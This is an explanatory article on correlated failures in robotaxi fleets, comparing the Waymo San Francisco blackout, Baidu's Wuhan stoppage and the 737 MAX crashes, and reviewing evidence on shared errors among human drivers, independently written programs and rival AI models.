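Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would have. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

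Other experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo has since attributed the delays to the backlog, which fits the timing better because the cars had driven through the blackout for hours before the trouble became widespread. Some trouble started before 5 pm, however. Firefighters had already moved a car at the substation, and city dispatchers had been calling Waymo's hotline since about 3 pm.

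In its filing, Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge", but Cummings told Axios that "California loses power all the time". Waymo's fleet had not faced the situation at that scale before. Koopman had warned of this scenario in 2024, but did not mention that the people helping the cars might be the weak point.

### How large was the San Francisco stoppage?

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of just under two per car. Some reports wrongly say that 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Both KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

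More than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves at most 64 in which somebody had to fetch the car, and SFCTA counted at least 63. The total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals, but it also counts an hour-long stop the same as a two-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without the durations, nobody outside the company can work out how many cars were stuck at the worst moment, the figure that matters most for emergency services.

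The city's records list 42 separate robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved several cars. In seven, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The city considers these numbers a serious undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It documented at least four instances of first responders moving the cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

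The surge that kept cars waiting also overloaded a second human service, Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. These delays slowed the removal of cars that had blocked a road. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

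Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to its current size. The checks were manageable when the fleet was small but became a hazard as it grew, even though the individual cars had got no worse.

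### Wuhan: a stoppage with no published explanation

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, has its largest Chinese fleet in Wuhan. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the fleet had more than 1,000 driverless cars in spring 2026. At 8:57 pm on 31 March, police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later article from the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100. That is around a tenth of the local fleet, though some of the other cars may have been parked at the time.

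In an interview quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger said the car moved off jerkily, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a fault in the driving system and a message that help would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an employee who blamed a network fault, and got out. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Lu Guanggu describes stopping one evening on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer, and about half an hour later a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because fast traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute journey took almost two hours.

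Early on 1 April, police announced that nobody had been injured and that the passengers had got out safely. However, videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stationary robotaxis, and iFeng mentions several such crashes. A car stopped in a fast lane is dangerous, so the lack of injuries was probably partly luck. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout the city the same day.

Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", a term too vague to identify the cause. The most popular explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a communications breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at once. The messages to passengers also support this explanation. The iFeng article presents the lost connection as the established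 cause but cites no source. If the explanation is correct, it is still unclear why the connection failed and why the cars could not at least pull over without it.

On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs, though some passengers could again order cars in outlying districts. In late November, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a review of the service's progress by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cited a statement by local officials that Apollo Go was running road tests in one district before a phased return to commercial service. The review mentions no official finding on the cause. Eight months after the stoppage, the best explanation is still an inference from what passengers heard and how the cars behaved.

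Chinese regulators seem to take the suspected weakness seriously. China paused robotaxi authorisations for several months, and a draft national safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to respond sensibly on its own when communications are unstable or remote help fails. This rule would make the server connection less important as a shared cause of failure, but cars would rely more on their onboard software, which every vehicle also shares.

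### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has had at least a partial analogue to correlated failure in centrally managed fleets, a risk The Next Web described as having "no analogue in conventional transport". Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same design, including a flight-control program called MCAS that, according to PBS, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor gave faulty readings. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157.

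Between the two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated how many more there would be. It used a method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM, which estimates the harm that a known fault will cause across a whole fleet. In outline, the calculation is

Expected deaths = flights over the fleet's life × probability of the fault per flight × probability that the fault causes a crash × deaths per crash

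The first three factors give the expected number of crashes. According to FlightGlobal, the analysis of 3 December 2018 estimated that the MAX would have as many as 15 further fatal crashes if nobody corrected the flaw, assuming the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft. That would have been one every two or three years. Gizmodo gives the corresponding death toll as 2,920.9, or about 195 per crash, though the method was much less precise than the decimal suggests.

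The third factor was how pilots would respond. On 7 November the FAA had issued an emergency directive reminding crews what to do if the nose pitched down. The analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow it and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If every crew that failed to do so crashed, 15 crashes would imply about 1,500 malfunctions over the fleet's life. If only 90 out of 100 crews had reacted in time, the same malfunctions would have caused 150 crashes. A modest error about how crews react under extreme stress could therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

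The second crash suggests that the estimate was much too low, though it could have been chance. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were flying before the grounding, so they accumulated at most about 106 aircraft-years between the analysis and the Ethiopian crash. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time would have been about 1 percent.

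Aerospace America reports that the FAA did not ground the MAX until after the second crash, because it believed the directive was sufficient. At a congressional hearing in December 2019, Stephen Dickson, by then head of the agency, declined to call the decision a mistake but conceded that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve".

The two MAX crashes show that a shared software design can kill hundreds of people even without many units failing together. The crashes were more than four months apart, and each began with a faulty reading on one aircraft, so they fit scattered triggering. The toll reached 346 because each airliner carried well over 100 people. A robotaxi carries only a few, so a flaw would have to cause far more crashes to kill as many. Those crashes could happen in one evening or accumulate over months while a company or regulator failed to recognise the pattern.

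TARAM also accounts for fleet size, which a simple failure rate does not. A flaw with the same probability per flight is expected to cause ten times as many deaths in a fleet ten times as large, whereas a permitted rate of deaths per mile is the same for 40 cars and 40,000. But TARAM's total is still an average, so correlation between failures doesn't raise it.

### Different failures, different harm

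| | San Francisco | Wuhan | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Too few remote workers for a surge in requests | Probably reliance on a connection to Baidu's servers | MCAS |
| Trigger | Blackout | Not established | Faulty sensor readings |
| Extent | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | About 100 cars out of more than 1,000 | 2 aircraft out of fewer than 400 |
| Timing | Mostly one evening | One evening | More than four months apart |
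| Main harm | Blocked roads; an ambulance and fire crews delayed | Stranded passengers; rear-end collisions | 346 deaths |

The two failures that affected many units at once caused no known deaths, while the one that killed hundreds of people affected two aircraft. This is partly because a car, unlike an airliner in flight, can stop. Stopping usually ends the immediate danger to a robotaxi's passengers, which is a good reason to design robotaxis to stop when they are in difficulty. This design also means that the most likely mass failure of a robotaxi fleet is many cars stopping at once.

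### When is it dangerous to stop?

A stationary car still creates risks for other people. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a robotaxi that immobilises itself to avoid a crash may increase the risk to society by obstructing emergency vehicles. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definition should include a minimum requirement, so that a car does not automatically qualify by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

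One stopped car usually does little harm if it is out of fast traffic, other drivers can get round it and somebody can move it soon. As more cars stop, it becomes harder for other drivers to get round them and for anybody to move them soon.

If an ambulance has two possible routes, each with a 1 percent chance of being blocked, and blockages are independent, both routes are blocked one time in 10,000. If ten times as many cars stop and the chance rises to 10 percent per route, both are blocked one time in 100, which is a hundred times as often. In a real blackout the blockages would not be independent, since neighbouring streets lose their signals together, so the chance that both routes are blocked would probably be higher still. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in San Francisco, so particular cars may have to be freed before others can move.

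Each car also stays stopped longer when many stop at once. A single car gets a remote worker's attention immediately, and a recovery crew if it needs one, but a car that is one of a hundred has to wait. The San Francisco ambulance encountered only one disabled Waymo car, but its 40-minute delay occurred while requests from the rest of the fleet were overwhelming the people who might have helped.

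Events that stop a whole fleet also tend to increase the need for clear roads. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency line received about 40 percent more calls than average and the fire department 58 percent more, mostly for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. An earthquake could be far worse, because it might start fires, destroy roads and cut communications at the same time. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman observes that even if 98 percent of vehicles respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has a lot of cars in trouble. The remaining 2 percent would be 20 cars, which could matter a great deal if they were on an evacuation route.

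Keeping the cars moving is not always safer than stopping them. If the rule for crossing dark intersections allowed too little caution, hundreds of cars would share the error, and some might hit other vehicles or pedestrians. Waymo's update lets its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", which should reduce the queue but replaces some risk of delay with some risk of collision. Pulling over away from traffic would avoid much of this dilemma, provided the car can find a suitable place without outside help. Even a single stopped car can be dangerous. In Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

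Crash statistics miss most of this harm. Waymo told KQED that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. If the comparison is fair, that is a safety margin of about k = 8, but it does not count a patient who suffers because an ambulance comes 40 minutes late. Requiring a lower crash rate would not have shortened the queue on 20 December. A regulator who wanted to include such harm would need data on where robotaxis stop, for how long and whom they delay.

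## Are human errors really independent?

Human drivers' errors are only partly independent, though the argument for a stricter standard assumes that each driver fails for their own reasons. Millions of people drive home from parties on the same night, and an icy bridge is slippery for everyone who crosses it. Daily crash counts show roughly how much these shared causes matter.

### More variation than chance allows

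If fatal crashes happened independently and at a constant rate, the number per day would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A country that averaged 100 fatal crashes a day would then have a standard deviation of 10, and about 95 percent of days would have between 80 and 120. Statisticians call counts overdispersed if their variance is greater than their mean.

US road deaths vary more from day to day than chance alone would produce. They averaged 103 a day in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Most Deadly Day*, but ranged from 59 on Tuesday 19 March to 161 on Saturday 8 June. By chance alone, even one day in the year would rarely have fallen outside the range of about 75 to 135. Some crashes kill several people, which makes deaths vary more than crashes, but the effect is small because the average fatal crash kills only about 1.1 people.

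Three longer sets of daily figures show the same thing. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, summarises US data for 9,132 days. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2020), in *When the market drives you crazy*, counted fatal US crashes between the stock market's opening and midnight on 6,550 trading days. *High Ambient Temperatures and Risk of Motor Vehicle Crashes in Catalonia, Spain* gives the number of crashes that killed or injured someone.

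| Data | Daily mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if independent | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1992–2016 (Thimons) | 145.1 | 33.3 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| US trading days, 1990–2015 (Giulietti and colleagues) | 37.4 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Catalonia, mid-May to mid-October 2000 | 64.6 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

The 7.6 figure is too high to use without adjustment. Thimons labels the counts as deaths, but they are probably drivers involved in fatal crashes, and one collision can add two or more drivers to the total. Both US series also cover about 25 years in which the roads became safer, which adds to the variance. The Catalan figure comes from a single summer, so this trend doesn't affect it.

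### How much of the variation is predictable?

Much of the extra variation follows the calendar. NHTSA counted an average of 99 fatal crashes a day in the US in 2024. The daily average ranged from 86 on Tuesdays to 120 on Saturdays, and from 82 in January to 109 in September. Differences between days of the week add about 132 to the variance of the daily count, and differences between months add about 73. Chance would add another 99, the same as the mean. The total is about 304, or three times the mean, without including the effects of holidays or storms.

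Part of this variation comes from people driving more. September had 33 percent more fatal crashes per day than January, but only 18 percent more per mile. Predictable variation is also less worrying than a shock, because hospitals can plan for busy Saturdays.

The economist Austin Smith (2014), in *Spring Forward at Your Own Risk*, used the date, weekday and year to explain about 75 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the number of daily fatal crashes from 2002 to 2011. This figure is slightly too high, because a model with a separate term for every date also fits some random variation. The remaining quarter combines chance with shared causes that don't follow the calendar, such as bad weather.

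The shared part of that remainder seems to be fairly small. *A Chronobiological Evaluation of the Acute Effects of Daylight Saving Time* (Fritz, VoPham and colleagues, 2020) adjusted US fatal crashes for season, weekday and year, and allowed for a "mild violation" of the assumption that the variance equals the mean. The width of its confidence interval suggests that the remaining variance was 1.5 to 2 times the mean.

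These ratios are easier to interpret as swings in risk. Suppose every driver's risk rises and falls together, and the standard deviation of that shared risk is c times its average. If there are m crashes a day on average, then

Variance ÷ mean = 1 + c²m

The calendar variation in 2024 corresponds to a swing, c, of about 14 percent, and the remaining variation in Fritz and colleagues' data corresponds to a swing of less than 10 percent. In the hypothetical fleet of 4,000 with r = 0.01, the year-to-year swing was more than 300 percent. The correlation between any two human drivers is tiny by comparison. With about 240 million licensed drivers, a daily correlation of about one in 100 million is enough to produce a 14 percent swing.

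Even the worst days for road deaths have not been many times worse than average. *Trend and Pattern Analysis of Highway Crash Fatality By Month and Day* (Liu, Chen and Utter, 2005) lists the deadliest day of each year from 1975 to 2003. The highest toll was 319 deaths, on Friday 21 December 1979, about 2.4 times the daily average for 1978 to 1982.

### The clock change

The spring clock change is the closest thing human drivers have to a fleet-wide update, because almost every American driver loses an hour on the same night. Fritz and colleagues studied its effects using data on 732,835 fatal crashes from 1996 to 2017. In the five workdays after the change, the risk of a fatal crash was 6 percent higher than in other weeks (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 9 percent), which amounts to about 28 extra fatal crashes a year. The increase had disappeared by the following weekend.

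When the US moved the spring clock change from April to March in 2007, the rise in crashes moved with it. The corresponding weeks without a clock change showed no increase. Smith, who used a different method and a shorter period, found a rise of 5.4 to 7.6 percent that lasted six days, and attributed it to lost sleep. The autumn change, when nobody loses an hour of sleep, had no overall effect in either study.

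The finding may not apply everywhere. *A systematic review of epidemiological studies into daylight-saving time & health*, which covers 157 studies, supports a rise in fatal crashes in the US but reports that some other places do not show one. Changes in daylight can also raise some risks while lowering others. *Daylight saving time and fatal crashes* (Woods, Weast and Monfort, 2025) examined the hours in which light conditions changed, over the five weeks before and after each clock change. In spring, fatal crashes rose by 12 percent among people in vehicles but fell among pedestrians.

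### Alcohol, the pandemic and ice

Alcohol has a larger effect than lost sleep. *Summer road trips mean more traffic deaths* (2017), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reports an average of 106 road deaths a day from 1998 to 2014, but 141 on 4 July and 135 on New Year's Day. IIHS links both peaks partly to drinking. The 4 July figure is about 22 percent above the July and August average of 116 deaths a day. The difference is larger on weekend nights. In 2024 there were 1,080 fatal crashes between midnight and 3 am on Sundays, compared with 351 in the same hours on Wednesdays. More people are probably on the road early on Sunday, but traffic alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

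The pandemic caused the largest recent shift in how Americans drive. Road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 39,000 in 2020, although people drove around 11 percent fewer miles. Deaths per mile rose by about a fifth, and at the 2019 rate there would have been 6,000 to 7,000 fewer deaths in 2020. Deaths rose again in 2021, to about 43,000. Federal analysts pointed to speeding, drinking and unworn seat belts. Some of the increase may have come from cautious people staying home while reckless ones kept driving. Either way, this shared cause killed thousands of people, far more than any flaw in a robotaxi fleet has. But the deaths were spread across a continent and many months, and the risk to a typical driver rose by a fraction rather than many times over.

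Pile-ups are different because the harm happens in one place within minutes. In February 2021, about 130 vehicles crashed on an icy stretch of Interstate 35W in Fort Worth, Texas, and six people died. In October 2023, thick fog and smoke on Interstate 55 in Louisiana led to a pile-up of more than 150 vehicles that killed at least seven. Both involved many times more vehicles than any cluster in the robotaxi recalls. In a pile-up, the ice or fog is a shared cause, and one crash also directly causes another because each wrecked car becomes an obstacle for the next driver.

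Human drivers can therefore produce a shock with a considerable S, but it affects only one stretch of road. Such shocks also account for a small share of fatal crashes. Of the 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, only 365 happened in snow or sleet, while 31,630 happened in normal weather.

### Shared causes that may not be real

Researchers who underestimate how much daily counts vary can easily mistake random variation for a shared cause. A 2018 study found that 12 percent more drivers were involved in fatal crashes on 20 April, an unofficial cannabis holiday, than on the same weekday one week earlier and later. *420 update* describes a reanalysis by Sam Harper and Adam Palayew. The increase shrank when they used more control days, and the estimate became less certain when they used a method that allowed for more variation. The increase in fatal crashes on 4 July remained after both changes.

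The choice of comparison days matters for ordinary holidays too. Thimons puts deaths on Memorial Day about 3 percent below those on a normal day, but Memorial Day always falls on a Monday, when fewer people die. *Motor vehicle fatalities during Memorial Day weekends, 1981–2016* compares the holiday weekend with ordinary weekends, and its totals imply about 9 percent more deaths during the holiday.

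Patel, Worsham and colleagues found in *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities* (2026) that US road deaths rose by nearly 15 percent on days when major albums came out, and suggested that phones had distracted drivers. Gaurav Sood tested this on seven albums from 2023 and 2024 and found an average increase of only 1.4 deaths, compared with about 23 for the original albums. He also found that one album accounted for 34 percent of the original effect (*Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?*, on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026). The album effect is probably much smaller than 15 percent, if it exists.

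The stock market seems to have a tiny effect on fatal crashes. Giulietti and colleagues found that a fall of one standard deviation in daily returns was associated with 0.6 percent more fatal crashes after the market opened. They found no such link for crashes before the opening, or for those involving only people aged 25 or under, who seldom own shares.

### Bias and noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide errors of judgement into two parts. Bias is the average error, which people share. Noise is the scatter of individual judgements around that average. The two combine as

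Average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose drivers overestimate how long they have to turn across oncoming traffic by 0.2 seconds on average, and their errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 second (both figures are invented). If those variations are independent, averaging over 10,000 drivers reduces the noise from 1 second to 0.01 seconds but leaves the bias at 0.2 seconds. Lost sleep after the clock change acts like a small extra bias, because it makes many drivers slower and hardly any quicker.

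Now suppose that an engineer could copy one of those drivers 10,000 times, and that this driver overestimates a particular gap by a full second. Every copy that meets the same scene will overestimate it by a second. An error that was noise among human drivers has become bias in the fleet. (A mixture of suppliers would restore some of the noise, though different AI models can share errors too.)

Noise is still harmful because, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein stress, noisy errors add up instead of cancelling out. An insurer loses money if one underwriter charges too little, and loses customers if another charges too much. Waiting too long at one junction does not undo a crash at another. Averaging makes the yearly number of crashes more predictable, but not smaller. Software that judges identical scenes identically removes noise, which their book counts among the main advantages of algorithms.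 A fleet could therefore have fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a less predictable total.

### Measuring the difference in correlation

Human errors are correlated too, so correlation within a fleet cannot by itself justify a stricter standard. The relevant quantity is how much more a fleet's risk varies than the risk of human drivers on the same roads at the same times.

Some shared causes of error, such as fog and ice, would largely cancel out in a comparison of human drivers with an automated fleet, although they may not affect both equally. Alcohol and lost sleep affect only the human drivers, so a fleet's risk might be steadier than theirs on 4 July or at 2 am on a Sunday. Faulty updates and overloaded remote operators affect only the fleet. A bad update could make a whole fleet much more dangerous overnight, and no known event has done that to nearly all human drivers.

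The ratio of variance to mean would be misleading for comparing human drivers with robotaxi fleets, because it depends on the number of crashes. With the same 14 percent swing as the whole country, a city that averaged one fatal crash a day would have a ratio of 1.02, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the ratio of 1 expected if crashes were independent. A small robotaxi fleet's crashes could look independent for the same reason. The percentage swing is a fairer measure because it does not depend on the number of vehicles, though estimating it requires data on many crashes.

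A short record can also miss rare events entirely. If a fleet's risk were ten times its normal level for one week of the year and constant for the other 51, its swing over the full year would be about 105 percent, but an analyst with data from only the 51 normal weeks would put it at zero. The US has recorded every fatal crash since 1975, through a pandemic and many severe winters, and no robotaxi company has a record nearly as long.

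## Would several suppliers or models break the correlation?

Using several suppliers would probably make failures among a city's robotaxis less correlated, but not independent. If four companies each ran a quarter of the cars, a bad update from one would leave the other three quarters running. But people who write programs separately often make the same mistakes, and AI models from rival companies share many errors.

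### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from the same specification. A computer runs every version on the same inputs and accepts the majority answer. If each version failed once in 1,000 tests and the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together once in a million tests.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran a million more tests on every program and compared the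 answers with those of a 28th program they trusted.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests, about a tenth as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

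About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make them give different answers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more fail on the same test only eight times. Even a shared mistake may cause few simultaneous failures if each program makes it in a different way.

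Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. The programs they tested were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contained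 them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting had therefore removed most of the scattered errors but left a set of shared ones, because the majority is wrong whenever two of the three programs make the same mistake.

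### When a situation is hard for everyone

Programmers can make the same mistakes without copying one another if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. For each input, they considered the share of all possible programs that would get it wrong. If p is the average of that share over all inputs, the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is

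Probability that both fail = p² + variance of the share that fails

The first term is the probability of joint failure under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 traffic situations is hard, and that two driving programs, developed without any contact between their developers, each fail in 10 percent of the hard situations and never in the easy ones. Each program then fails in 0.1 percent of all situations. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one situation in a million. Instead, both fail in 10 percent of 10 percent of the hard situations, which is one in 10,000 of all situations, or 100 times as often.

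Shared difficulty also limits what voting can achieve. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they assumed a distribution in which most inputs were easy and a few were hard. Under that assumption, voting among five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. To reach a failure rate below one in a billion, a designer would have needed 17 programs instead of five. Voting raises the failure rate on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote fails 65 percent of the time with three programs and 68 percent with five.

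Two systems can fail together less often than independent systems would if different situations are hard for each. In the traffic example, if the second program's hard situations never overlapped with the first's, the two would never fail together. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to such differences and shows that using different development methods can make simultaneous failures less likely. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults behind correlated failures. For robotaxis, this suggests that a second company with similar sensors and methods would add less protection than one with a different approach.

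### Can a better shared algorithm make things worse?

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People often compare it to planting a single variety of crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, their rankings are identical, so the second firm gets no independent assessment. Two human evaluators make separate mistakes, so the second may spot someone the first missed.

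In a simple example, two firms hire from three candidates, one good and two equally poor. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50 percent of the time, and an algorithm does so 56 percent of the time. Otherwise, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate 78 percent of the time. If both use human evaluators, one of them does so 81 percent of the time. But each firm improves its own chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and the good candidate is hired less often.

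Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. The loss may be modest in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

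The result depends on competition for the same candidates, and most driving decisions involve no similar competition. A robotaxi that correctly stops for a pedestrian doesn't prevent the next one from doing the same. Route choice is closer, because the best detour for one car may clog if every car takes it, as in an evacuation. But for ordinary crashes, the result is not a reason to prefer several less accurate driving systems to one better system.

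### Do rival AI models make different mistakes?

Driving software increasingly relies on models that learn from data, so its mistakes may come from gaps in the data as well as from programming errors. The best measurements of errors shared between rival models come from language models rather than driving software.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and checked how often they had picked the same wrong answer. The researchers used two existing sets of results:

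| Results from | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On questions that both models got wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. These percentages leave out questions that either model got right, so they don't show how often two models are wrong at the same time.

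Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms screening applicants for the same job, each using a randomly chosen language model. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. Applicants therefore had far fewer than 20 separate chances, even though each firm chose its model at random.

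Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with two possible answers, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree 82 percent of the time. If two models with the same accuracy agreed 91 percent of the time, their CAPA would be 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain the trend.

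Studies from 2026 give mixed results on how much changing suppliers helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better, and finds that the type of model mattered much more than the company. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight models, which are published for anyone to run.

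*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from using different models. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44 percent when the programs came from different models. But failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and unusual situations are also where a robotaxi most needs a second system to catch errors.

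Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail, and those failures would matter most to a city that relied on several suppliers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain.

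*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three rival models on 568 forecasting questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Rival driving systems may differ from one another more than language models do. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while a robotaxi company can train on recordings from its own cars and choose its own sensors. But as companies fix the common mistakes, their remaining failures may come from the same rare situations. None of these studies measured whether this happens in driving.

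### Several systems inside one car

Using different systems inside one car can prevent a failure, because the second may catch the first one's mistake. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, studied a self-driving golf cart that measured distances with both a stereo camera and lidar. They recommend using several sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels. They conclude from earlier experiments with conventional software that adding a second, different system typically makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely.

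Redundancy also adds parts that can fail. In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) compared designs with one control computer to designs with several. The single-computer designs were more reliable overall, but the designs with several were more robust to common-cause failures.

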